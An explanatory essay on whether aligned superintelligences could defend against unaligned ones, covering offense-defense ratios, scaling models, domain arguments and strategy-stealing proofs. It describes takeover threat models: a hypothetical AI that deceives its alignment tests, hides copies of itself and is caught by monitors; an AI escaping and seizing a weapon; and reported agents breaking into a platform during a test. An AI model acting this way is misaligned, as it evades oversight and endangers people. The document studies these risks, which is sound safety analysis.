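# The offense-defense balance between aligned and unaligned superintelligences

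## What does the claim that aligned superintelligences could protect us say?

The offense-defense balance between aligned and unaligned superintelligences is a comparison between the resources a very powerful AI system whose goals conflict with human interests would need to attack successfully and the resources equally powerful systems working for people would need to defeat the attack. The concept comes from security studies, where scholars ask whether a given weapon or fortification favours the attacker. Applying it to superintelligence is speculative. Nobody has built one, so writers rely mostly on analogies, simple models and the behaviour of weaker AI.

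Optimists hope that if most superintelligences are aligned, they could permanently protect humanity from the rest. They imagine roughly the following situation. Several companies and governments run superintelligent systems, and most of these systems do what they should, but a few don't. One of the few might come from a training run that went wrong without anyone noticing, and another might have been released on purpose. More may appear the next year, because the knowledge needed to build them keeps spreading.

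### The terms

From here on, "superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task that matters for gaining or keeping power. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They write that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) prefer the term "takeover-level AI" because a system might be able to seize control of the world well before it reaches superintelligence. In one of their scenarios, a system is superhuman only at certain things, such as hacking, and plans about as well as a person.

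An aligned system reliably acts for the people it serves, either by following their instructions or by sharing their values. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues for following instructions in Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025). He wants AI to follow a written specification exactly where it is clear, and in a way ordinary people would find reasonable where it is not. The AI would appeal to higher values only to fill gaps. Barak accepts that such an AI could not act as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when the Soviet officer decided on his own judgment that a warning of American missiles was false.

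If a compliant superintelligence protecting us noticed an unaligned rival gaining strength, it would report the rival and wait for orders. A superintelligence that shared human values might attack at once, but people would then have to trust its judgment about when and whom to attack.

Unaligned systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests, but they need not hate anyone. Rendall and colleagues worry mainly about harm as an unintended by-product, for instance when a system consumes resources that people need to live. As evidence that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, they cite the official and independent reports on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

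A system that obeys a hostile human is better called "misused" than "unaligned". Barak grants that somebody could write a specification amounting to "do maximum harm", which a perfectly compliant AI would carry out. The distinction matters to defenders because a misused system has an owner whom they can arrest, threaten or bargain with. otto.barten and Martin count both misused and unaligned systems as offense. They also mention owners who want their AI to take over because they sincerely believe it would run the world better than people do.

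The last term, defensive equilibrium, means a lasting state in which unaligned systems exist or keep appearing, but none can gain by attacking or succeed if it tries. Barak describes the present world order in a similar way. Societies spend more on defense, policing and safety than criminals, terrorist groups and rogue states spend on harm, so these groups persist without ever coming close to taking over.

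### Three claims in one

People who say that aligned AI would protect humanity may mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another.

People who claim that aligned superintelligences could protect us may mean prevention, in which aligned systems stop anyone from building an unaligned superintelligence or catch one before it has gathered resources. They may mean resistance, in which the aligned side survives an attack and defeats an unaligned system that already has money, computers, and perhaps factories and weapons. Resistance is much harder than prevention. Or they may mean permanence, in which aligned systems could keep up prevention or resistance indefinitely.

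An invented case from otto.barten and Martin helps distinguish these. A technology consortium develops an AI, LogiCore-7, that plans and writes code at an advanced level and can talk people into acting against their own interests. It passes every alignment test, although its real aim is to maximise its own control over the network. After deployment, it hides spare copies of itself in neighbouring systems, labels them as protection against faults, and gets into the industrial controls of partner warehouses. Security software run by another body detects odd encrypted traffic, and a separate monitor detects that the AI is using far too much computing power to copy itself. Analysts connect the two alarms with the help of AI advisers, and human operators cut LogiCore-7 off from the network before it can consolidate its control.

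The story has a happy ending, but only as a case of prevention. The defenders won because they moved before LogiCore-7 had much to fight with. Whether the same people and tools could have beaten it a year later, with its copies spread over thousands of machines, is a question about resistance, and the story leaves it open. It also describes one AI on one occasion. (And the writers chose the ending, of course. The case illustrates how a layered defense is supposed to work and carries no weight as evidence that it would.)

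Prevention also has a political side, where superintelligence may change less than one would expect. A government with political support can already block an AI project before deployment without using AI. Without that support, blocking the project is illegal, and an AI acting for law-abiding people could not lawfully do it either. On this analysis, which otto.barten and Martin share, aligned systems would mainly help after deployment, by delaying or removing the point at which a takeover becomes irreversible.

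Aligned superintelligences could be very likely to defeat any given attack and still fail to protect us permanently. Suppose the aligned side has a 99% chance of winning any war against an unaligned superintelligence, and a challenger strong enough to start one appears every ten years. Humanity's chance of surviving all ten wars of the first century is about 90%. Over a thousand years, with a hundred wars, it drops to 37%, and over five thousand years to less than 1%. Eventual defeat is therefore nearly certain unless the odds improve from one war to the next or the wars stop.

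Rendall and colleagues see the same mistake in attitudes to nuclear weapons. Decades without a nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will hold forever, although the researchers think it is statistically almost certain to fail eventually. They fear that apparent success with aligned AI could make governments and companies complacent in the same way.

### Where the idea comes from

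The hope for this kind of defense is older than modern AI. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that would build things atom by atom, K. Eric Drexler worried that self-replicating devices could destroy the living world. He proposed an "active shield", an automated defense that would hunt down dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. The later AI debate has the same structure, in which both sides use the same technology and the defense has to run by itself because people are too slow.

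Whether such shields could work was an open question from the start. In a mailing list message titled *Re: Hanson antiproliferation method?*, Bostrom (1997) asked if anyone knew of work on the feasibility of active shields against an enemy with nanotechnology. He was replying to Anders Sandberg, who had said he would invest in several shields and make each a little different from everybody else's. Bostrom reported that Drexler believed a stable situation was possible.

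*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes another route to safety. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity is powerful enough to threaten. Such a machine might stay nearly invisible in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, including security. With good enough surveillance and other security technology, it might last forever.

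A singleton could bring permanent stability by ending the contest, whereas in a defensive equilibrium the rivals remain but fail to win. However, a bad singleton would be just as hard to remove, and the whole civilisation would fail with it. The two arrangements are also not sharply separated. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a world of many independent agents who all enforce one moral code, so a large group of aligned AIs that jointly suppressed every unaligned newcomer might qualify. From here on, "singleton" refers only to a single decision-maker able to prevent any challenge to its control of the world, which keeps the two arrangements distinct.

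The best-known version of the hope that good AI will stop bad AI goes back to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. In a passage that Luke Muehlhauser reproduces, LeCun imagines that someone has built a malevolent AGI, and he proposes building a narrow AI whose only purpose is to destroy it. He reasons that, given equal computing resources, the narrow AI should win because it devotes everything to this goal, while the AGI has to spend part of its effort on taking over the world. LeCun closed the passage with a mock computer tag marking it as not really serious, so it should not be treated as his considered case. The sketch is still useful because its assumptions are easy to see. It assumes that the two sides have equal resources, that the defender has nothing to look after except the fight, and that a dangerous AGI would have to be malevolent by design. Rendall and colleagues deny the last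 assumption.

In a 2019 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano stated this hope more precisely as the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that a human group of similar size could also do whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain lasting influence. The assumption concerns shares of long-run influence, so it is more about permanence than about who wins any one battle.

Barak makes the claim most bluntly, writing on the blog Windows on Theory in 2025 that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated fifty or more nuclear bombs. With that arsenal it might well have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated, because what counts is power relative to others. Barak expects that an unaligned superintelligence could do massive harm, and he concedes that humanity would be doomed if only one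 superintelligence existed and it wanted to destroy us. But he denies that there is some absolute level of intelligence at which the existence of one hostile system would be enough to doom humanity.

### Why solving alignment would not settle it

The offense-defense balance still matters once researchers know how to align a superintelligence, because a method for building aligned systems does not by itself stop other people from building unaligned ones.

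Barten builds on this point in an argument he calls Murphy's law for AGI. In a world with many AGIs, a bad actor will eventually appear, or someone will try to align a takeover-level system and fail. If the balance favours offense, everyone else's success at alignment will not protect them from that one system. Anyone who claims that their own alignment project lowers the risk of extinction must therefore believe that aligned AI could stop an unaligned rival.

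Barten lists ways to survive that don't depend on aligned systems beating unaligned ones in the open. The first project to reach AGI might advance so fast that it could block all the others or carry out a single drastic act that makes the world safe, though either would currently be illegal. A treaty might keep unsafe projects from starting. States might also deter each other by threatening to sabotage any rival's dangerous AI program.

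The premise that somebody will fail is more likely to hold if there are many projects. A 2020 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Rendall and colleagues cite, counted 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If twenty projects each had an independent 5% chance of producing an unaligned superintelligence, the chance of at least one would be about 64%. In the longer run, Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely accessible hardware, which would add many more projects.

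Still, Barten's "always" is too strong for the near term. Most of those 72 programs had no prospect of building a superintelligence, and few programs will be serious contenders as long as the work requires enormous data centers. Their failures would not be independent either. A state that found a reliable alignment method would have good reason to share it, as the United States shared technology against unauthorised nuclear launches with the Soviet Union, and other states would probably adopt it. That would reduce accidents everywhere at once, but it would do little about people who want an unaligned or destructive system. The argument gets stronger over longer periods, and lasting protection would have to hold for a very long time.

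### What the hope depends on

At least four conditions have to hold together.

Aligned superintelligences can protect us only if they exist in time. When Barak wrote, he said that nobody knew how to make AI comply with its specification as reliably as high-stakes uses demand. He also doubted that there would be a quiet period between the arrival of AIs that are expert safety researchers and the spread of powerful AI agents through the economy.

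For aligned superintelligences to protect us, the defenders must have enough resources. They may not, even if most of the world's AI is aligned, because, as Windows on Theory points out, computing power can go to attack, defense or ordinary business. An aligned system that routes parcels doesn't contribute to defense until someone assigns it to that work.

Aligned superintelligences must also have permission to act. The people and companies in charge of an aligned AI have to obey the law, which an unaligned AI can ignore. As otto.barten and Martin remark, LeCun's good AI may not be allowed to stop the bad one.

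Finally, the defenders must stay aligned, and the conflict itself could change them. Rendall and colleagues warn that initial success in aligning a system doesn't guarantee that it will stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

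## What does an offense-defense balance measure, and how does it change with scale?

The aligned side could meet all four of these conditions and still lose if attacking took far fewer resources than defending. Scholars of war have argued for almost fifty years about how to measure that difference. Their definitions apply fairly well to AI, but their historical conclusions are harder to apply.

### A ratio of costs

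The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea of an offense-defense balance its classic form in 1978. As Garfinkel and Dafoe note in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Jervis used it to mean both how much spending on attack achieves against spending on defense and how much a side gains by moving first. A side can have one of these advantages without the other. Two gunfighters with identical pistols have spent the same amount, but whoever draws first will probably win.

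Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), set the first-move advantage aside and define the balance as a ratio. They divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a state must spend $3 million on its army to beat a neighbour that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. A higher ratio is better for the defender. (Garfinkel and Dafoe turn the fraction upside down, so in their graphs a high number favours the attacker.)

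Who wins depends on each side's resources as well as the ratio. An attacker with five times the defender's resources succeeds even at 3:1, and one with less than a third of them fails even at 1:3. Suppose an unaligned superintelligence puts 1% of the world's computing power into an attack and the aligned side puts 10% into defense. The attack succeeds only if the ratio is 1:10 or more favourable to offense. In his comparison with North Korea, Barak expects the hostile side to have so many fewer resources that the exact ratio would hardly matter.

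Analysts can measure the balance in units other than computing power, such as money, military capability, or how much each side gives up to fight. The choice of unit matters for AI because an unaligned system might steal its computers. A stolen data center is as useful in a fight as a purchased one, but it costs the attacker far less.

People also use "offense-dominant" loosely. In studies of war, it often means only that conquest is easier than usual, since attackers have nearly always needed more resources than defenders.

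Glaser and Kaufmann's definition treats an attack as something that either works or doesn't. Garfinkel and Dafoe allow for partial success by using a contest success function, a formula that economists use to study competition:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests, and E[S] is the attacker's expected success, measured for instance in territory captured or power stations shut down. One can ask how much the attacker must invest to reach a given level of success, or how well the attacker would do if both sides invested the same amount.

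### Every conflict has its own balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe often prefer the phrase "an" offense-defense balance to "the" balance, because the ratio depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the two sides. When scholars describe how "the" balance shifted over the centuries, they mostly mean the balance for European states trying to take each other's land.

An essay in The Course Correct (2026) illustrates this with imaginary countries. Countryland wants to seize half of mountainous Nationplace, and attacking would cost three times as much as defending (3:1). If Countryland wanted all of Nationplace, the ratio might fall to 1:1, because Nationplace's small population would have to spread out across the entire territory. If Countryland instead attacked the exposed coasts of a third country, Stateground, the ratio might be 1:2.

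Whether AI favours offense therefore depends on what each side is trying to achieve. An unaligned system trying to keep one copy of itself on a forgotten server has a much easier task than one trying to bring down every government. Defenders may need to keep the power grid running through an attack or to find and delete every copy of the attacker, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

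Each side also has one balance as attacker and another as defender. In the example, Countryland's attack on Nationplace has a ratio of 3:1, which favours defense. But Nationplace has built its whole army for attack, and Countryland lies open, so an attack in the other direction has a ratio of 1:6. The Course Correct essay multiplies the two into a "compound" balance:

3:1 × 1:6 = 1:2

Offense has the advantage overall, and the essay concludes that both countries have reason to strike first. Countryland would be at a disadvantage when attacking, but at a bigger one when defending.

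This conclusion assumes that Nationplace needs about as many resources to attack as to defend itself. Multiplying the ratios compares the product of the two attack requirements with the product of the two defense requirements, which doesn't show what each country would prefer without that assumption. Suppose Nationplace needs 10 units to defend itself and only 1 to attack. Countryland then needs 30 to attack and 6 to defend, so it should defend itself rather than attack, although the compound balance is still 1:2. The more general lesson, that good defenses don't give a country the ability to disarm its enemy, still holds.

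The aligned side would need to both resist attacks and catch unaligned systems early. Its ability to resist depends on the offense-defense balance when it is the defender. To catch an unaligned system early, it has to attack, and the unaligned system can defend itself by hiding, copying itself or sheltering in a country that refuses to cooperate. Excellent computer security at home contributes little to that search. An unaligned system that expects a search also has a reason to strike before it is ready, much as Countryland did.

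Improving one balance can make another worse. In the essay, Countryland builds impenetrable walls, which raise its compound balance with Nationplace from 1:2 to 3:1. But Stateground secretly owns biological weapons, which it hasn't used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear, and if the balance with Stateground drops to 1:50, the geometric mean of the two balances is about 1:4. By that measure, Countryland is worse off than before. The essay leaves open whether averaging is the right way to combine conflicts, but it probably isn't when one of them could destroy the country.

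Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, ask how releasing an AI system changes the safety of society as a whole, instead of comparing pairs. On their account, the answer depends on what the system can do, who can use it, how easily they can modify it, how it spreads and what safeguards surround it. They think attackers often start with an advantage, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. This wider view suits a world of many AI systems, but it has no simple ratio, and nobody has found a satisfactory number to use instead.

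### When both sides grow

Superintelligence would greatly increase the resources both sides could use in a conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the offense-defense balance is often not a fixed ratio, so equal growth on both sides can change it. If the ratio were fixed, an attacker who needed $3 million to beat a defender spending $1 million would need $6 million to beat one spending $2 million.

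A wall that covers a whole border is far more than twice as useful as one that covers half of it, because attackers can walk around the half wall. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line but didn't extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, the war might have gone notably better for France.

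Garfinkel and Dafoe model this as an invasion. The front has ten points, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through there. Neither side can usefully put more than one unit of troops at a single point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. With one unit of troops on each side, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 units in the fighting and gets 0.8 through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 units get through. With four, 0.8 units do. With five, none get through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't fit enough troops at any point to overwhelm it.

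Growth on both sides helps the attacker at first, while there are gaps in the defense, and helps the defender later, once it can fill them.

Software flaws follow the same pattern. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz used four of them in Windows alone. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a system has N flaws, the attacker looks for A of them and the defender for D, and the attacker can expect to hold this many zero-days:

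E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The formula multiplies the number of flaws the attacker finds by the share of flaws the defender missed. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds a share a of them, the result is 100·a(1 − a).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows (average) | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
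| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | about 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | about 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.99% | about 0.01 | 1% |

The formula gives only averages, so the last column relies on a simplifying assumption that each side has the same independent chance of finding each flaw. If each side instead found exactly 99 flaws, the attacker would have a usable one 99% of the time, because it would have none only when both sides had missed the same flaw.

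The two columns matter to different attackers. A criminal gang that profits from stolen data cares about the average, which falls from 25 to 9 as both sides improve from 50% to 90%. The same improvement barely affects an attacker that needs only one way in. Its chances drop substantially only when the defender has found almost every flaw, and the more flaws a system has, the larger the share the defender must find.

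The model still gives optimists some support, because it shows that a thorough defender can hold out against a smarter attacker when the number of flaws is finite. If there are 100 flaws and the defender has found 99% of them, an attacker that finds all 100 has only one zero-day on average, about as many as an attacker that finds 99%. If the defender has found every flaw, even the most intelligent attacker has no zero-days.

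But the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest and that finding a flaw is as good as fixing it. In practice, programmers keep writing new code, which can bring new flaws. And if a defender has limited attention and can only monitor the flaws it finds, better search on both sides may help the attacker. In another respect the model is too pessimistic about defense, because it treats the two sides' discoveries as unrelated, whereas similar AI tools might find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the short-run effect of automated search is ambiguous. In the long run they expect it to favour defense decisively if defenders can find the great majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

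The pattern has exceptions, such as missile defense. In both models, a defender who fully covers a point is safe there, and with enough investment it can cover every point. A ship can't get full coverage from interceptors, because they would get in each other's way if packed into a solid wall. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying the missile it targets, and each side fires the same number. If both fire ten, one missile gets through on average, and if both fire a thousand, a hundred do. More investment on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker. Drones can hover, coordinate and take on several opponents in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, though far from certain, that a large enough defensive swarm could seal off the air around a target.

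Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three ways technology can shift the offense-defense balance. It can increase how much both sides invest, change how an existing kind of conflict works, or create a new kind of conflict. Their optimistic long-run result concerns the first. A new kind of conflict restarts the process with new defensive gaps that nobody has begun to fill, and superintelligent researchers might create new kinds quickly. Lasting safety would then require either that no new weapons remain to be invented or that defenders discover each one early enough to prepare.

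Equal growth on both sides may eventually favour defenders, but humanity first has to survive the period in which it favours attackers. Nobody knows how long that period would be or whether it lies ahead. An aligned side that only keeps pace with its rivals would have to go through it.

### Has technology often upset the balance?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2023 that big shifts in the offense-defense balance are rare. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of people killed in war each year varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to air raids. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because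 attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker must protect his own computers, so a technology that makes attack or defense easier may change the balance of power less than one would expect.

His follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (2024), adds that defenders adapt. Accurate long-range rifles made it far easier to shoot a president, but the main result was armoured cars and bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any countermeasure that works and costs less than the ships it would save. The more a new weapon threatens, the more its targets can justify spending to neutralise it.

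This is a good reason to distrust forecasts in which only attackers improve. It doesn't show that an affordable countermeasure exists or will arrive in time. An asteroid heading for Earth in 1825 would have threatened everything people valued, but no amount of money could have bought a way to deflect it. Navies and bodyguards can also learn from a first loss, whereas nobody could adapt if the first successful attack were a takeover.

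The record of war deaths is weaker evidence still, because deaths don't measure the balance. Machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders in the First World War, yet helped make it long and bloody. The usual view is that easy attack leads to more wars, but James Fearon argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, a draft paper that goes back to 1997, that the history of military technology and organisation suggests the reverse. One possible reason is that easy conquest makes war a bigger gamble, which may deter cautious leaders. The balance could therefore change a lot while the death rate stayed steady.

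Even if the offense-defense balance doesn't change in the long run, a short-run change can still be disastrous for the losing side. Many societies were conquered or wiped out by neighbours who were only temporarily stronger, and it didn't help the victims if those neighbours later lost their advantage. A pessimist about AI could therefore be right even if unaligned AI had the advantage for only one such period.

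The deepest problem with using human conflict as a guide is that almost every human conqueror has wanted a place to live afterwards. Human attackers breathe the same air as their victims, catch the same diseases and eat from the same fields, so they have to fear their own weapons. This is a large part of Tabarrok's explanation for why the balance stays stable. An unaligned AI that no longer depended on human labour could make the atmosphere unbreathable with little risk to itself, while people would have to move into sealed habitats to survive. Human treatment of rainforests or rats may be a closer comparison than human wars.

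This objection is also weaker for an AI that still needs people to run its power stations and chip factories. Attacking them would disrupt its own supplies, so it has a stake in a habitable Earth until robots can replace those workers. Until then, the history of war is somewhat more informative. It also helps with narrower questions, such as whether people could keep an AI from seizing control of nuclear weapons. Tabarrok's evidence is best read as support for rough stability among many human groups that depend on the same environment, which is not the case that worries pessimists most.

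### Strong and weak domains

The conflicts discussed so far each took place in one domain, such as land war or software, but a superintelligence could attack in several. According to Corsi and colleagues, the same AI system can favour offense in one domain and defense in another. In a table they call speculative, otto.barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favouring offense today and computer security as moderately favouring it. They rate the other domains, including physical defense, persuasion of individuals and competition for economic resources, as uncertain or dependent on context.

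In what they call the single domain theorem, otto.barten and Martin argue that strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another, because offense breaks the entire defense if it can win in any one domain that is sufficient for takeover. This follows from the meaning of "sufficient". If winning the biological fight is enough to take over, no amount of computer security can reverse the result. Whether any single domain is sufficient for takeover remains an open question.

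Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes the opposite view. He says that one domain favouring offense isn't a failure in itself, because domains that favour defense can compensate, as they often have. For example, cannons made castles useless, but he isn't sure that physical warfare as a whole favours offense more than it did a thousand years ago.

Both can be right, because they concern different attacks. Strength in one domain can compensate for weakness in another when an attack has to pass through the strong domain first. Someone trying to release an engineered disease may first have to break into a laboratory's computers, pay for materials and get a person to handle them. Good security at any of these steps could stop the attack, even if nothing could stop the disease after its release. Compensation also works when the defenders can keep fighting after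 a loss, as a king who lost a castle could still raise an army.

A strong defense in one domain stops helping once the attacker reaches another domain where a loss is final. For example, secure computers can't cure people after a sufficiently deadly disease has spread. A strong defense also doesn't help if the attacker has a route around it.

otto.barten and Martin's own example of a decisive attack is less hopeless than the theorem suggests. An AI escapes from its training environment, persuades somebody to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again. They describe this as a short sequence that defenders must interrupt. But it runs through containment, persuasion and weapons security, and the defenders need to win at only one of them.

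An attacker is more likely to succeed when an attack has fewer necessary steps or more alternative routes. Suppose an attack has three independent steps and the attacker has an even chance at each. The attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. If the attacker can try five independent routes of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49%. Much of the disagreement between Buterin and his critics is about how many short routes exist.

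Pessimists can make the same point about whole technologies. If superintelligence squeezes decades of invention into a few years, it may produce one dangerous technology after another, and people would have to survive them all. With ten independent dangers and a 95% chance of surviving each, the chance of surviving all ten is about 60%. Raising that to 95% would require about a 99.5% chance of surviving each danger.

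The argument is easy to abuse. The 95% figure is invented, and anyone can make the total look worse by splitting one danger into two and giving each half the original odds. The dangers are also unlikely to be independent, since the same aligned systems and governments would have to deal with all of them. Excellent defenders would probably handle every danger, while incompetent or corrupt ones may fail against several.

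The chance of surviving all ten dangers is higher when failures tend to occur together than when they are independent. If the chance of surviving each danger is still 95%, but there is a 4% chance that the defenders would fail against all ten and failures are otherwise independent, the chance of surviving all ten is about 86%. It would be 95% if all ten outcomes were always the same, and only 50% if no two failures could coincide.

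Correlation has the opposite effect on layers of defense against the same danger. otto.barten and Martin recommend a "Swiss cheese" defense, in which several imperfect layers cover each other's holes. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks let through one in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same attacks. The layers could easily miss the same attacks if a single company supplied the AI for all of them, or if one training method left them with the same blind spot.

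The attacker can also choose among the dangers. Suppose people would survive nine of the ten dangers with 99% probability and the tenth with only 59%. The average is still 95%, but an intelligent attacker that knows the weakness will choose the tenth.

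## Can an aligned majority keep its share by copying the minority's strategy?

An aligned side that can't prepare for every danger in advance might still keep its share of power by copying its rival's strategy. If it is much larger than its rival and can do whatever the rival does, any method that makes the rival more powerful should also work for the aligned side, on a much larger scale. People in AI safety call this strategy-stealing, a term from the mathematics of board games.

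### Strategy-stealing in board games

In the game of Hex, two players take turns colouring the cells of a board of hexagons. Red wins by connecting the top edge to the bottom, and Blue by connecting the left edge to the right. A full board always contains exactly one such connection, so there are no draws. The mathematician John Nash showed that the first player can always win with perfect play.

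Suppose the second player in Hex had a winning strategy. The first player could then colour any cell, pretend it was still blank, and follow that strategy herself. If the strategy later required the cell she had already coloured, she would colour another one instead. An extra cell never hurts in Hex, so she would be certain to win. Both players can't be certain to win, so the second player has no winning strategy. Since Hex can't end in a draw, the first player must have one.

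A strategy-stealing proof shows that the second player has no winning strategy, so there is no real strategy to copy. The first player learns that she can win, but not how. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) studies two broad classes of games in which strategy-stealing works, one of which includes Hex. It proves that finding a good first move in these classes is PSPACE-hard, although some individual games in them are easy. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists for the hardest of those problems. In a simpler example from the paper, a player chooses her side before the start of a game that cannot end in a draw. One of the two choices must be a winning one, but to know which, she would have to work out who wins the original game.

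Strategy-stealing doesn't work in every game. In chess, a player sometimes has only bad moves and would rather pass, so an extra move can hurt. In Go, the second player now usually gets bonus points, which make the starting position unequal.

The use of symmetry carries over to AI. If both sides have the same options with the same results, any advantage available to one is also available to the other. Much of the rest doesn't carry over, because a conflict over the future has many participants acting at the same time, outcomes ranging from total victory to total defeat, and no full list of legal moves. But an unaligned AI would have a real strategy that the aligned side could copy.

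### Taylor's theorem

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proved a version of the argument for many players who act at once. In her game, each of n players picks an action from the same list. There is also an unknown fact about the world, X, which may affect what the actions achieve. Player i then receives a share sᵢ of everything there is to win:

sᵢ(X, a₁, …, aₙ) ≥ 0 and s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1

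The shares are never negative and always add up to 1, so Taylor calls this a unit-sum game. The game is symmetric if two players who swap actions also swap shares, while everybody else's share stays the same. What a player gets then depends on what she and the others do, and never on who she is. (Symmetry is easier to define in words than in symbols. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, shows that one tempting formula forces everybody to receive the same payoff once there are three or more players. Taylor wrote down that formula too, but her proof needs only the definition in words.)

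X can be anything the players disagree about. In an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, Taylor imagines that the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years and nobody knows which. If 60% of the solar panels people buy absorb green light, an AI can spend 60% of its owner's panel budget on green panels and 40% on blue ones. An owner with 5% of the world's panels will have 5% of the energy whichever colour the sun turns. The AI can do this without knowing anything about the sun, as long as it knows which panels everybody else is buying.

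A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together. Its policy gives the probability of each possible combination of its members' actions. Taylor's main result, Theorem 2, applies to any coalition with at least (k−1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. Given the policies of all the other players, such a coalition has a policy that earns it at least (k−1)/k of the shares on average, whatever X is.

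To prove this, treat all the players outside the coalition as a single opponent with m members. The opponent has at most 1/k of the players, so the coalition has at least (k−1) × m. The coalition divides itself into k−1 groups of m players each, and any leftover players can act however they like. Each group independently samples its actions from the opponent's policy.

There are now k groups of the same size, counting the opponent, and they all follow the same policy. If the opponent and one of the aligned groups swapped actions, they would also swap shares, because the game is symmetric. But the swapped combination was exactly as likely to come up as the original one. The two groups must therefore receive the same share on average, and the same goes for every other group. Call this average share e. Since all the shares add up to 1,

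k × e + (the share of the leftover players) = 1

The leftover players can't have a negative share, so e is at most 1/k. On average, the opponent gets at most 1/k and the coalition gets the rest, which is at least (k−1)/k.

Suppose there are 100 equally powerful players, 99 aligned and one unaligned. Here k is 100 and each group is a single player. The unaligned player has a 70% chance of putting everything into robot factories and a 30% chance of putting everything into chip design. Each aligned player chooses independently with the same odds. All 100 players are in the same position, so each can expect 1% of the total and the aligned side can expect 99%.

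Each "player" in this calculation is a unit of power, so one company might count as several players. The guarantee depends on how many units copy the rival. If only nine of the 99 aligned players copied the rival and the other 90 did something useless, the proof would guarantee only that the rival gets no more than a tenth.

The 99% is also only an average. If a single winner takes everything, the unaligned player still has a 1% chance of being that winner. In the theorem, that chance is equivalent to a guaranteed 1% share, but the two are very different for the people whose future is at stake.

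### Smaller majorities

The guarantee is weaker for majorities that don't divide evenly into groups of the opponent's size. For example, a coalition with 60% of the players, facing an opponent with 40%, can form only one group that large, with 20% of the players left over. So k is 2, and the theorem guarantees the coalition only half the shares.

| Aligned share of the players | Average share the theorem guarantees |
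|---|---|
| 45% | nothing |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 66% | 50% |
| 67% | 66.7% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 85% | 83.3% |
| 99% | 99% |

No better proof could show that the 60% coalition always gets its full 60%, because Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, found symmetric zero-sum games that a majority is bound to lose. In a zero-sum game, the gains and losses always cancel out.

In the simplest game, five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays one dollar, and those who chose the less popular colour split the money. Suppose two players form a team and choose one colour each. If the other three all choose blue, they lose three dollars and the pair gains three. The other three do best by splitting up, for instance with two on blue and one on red. Those on blue then pay three dollars in total and the two on red get $1.50 each, so the pair gains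 50 cents and the other three lose 50 cents between them. The other three can't do better even if they see the pair's choices before making their own.

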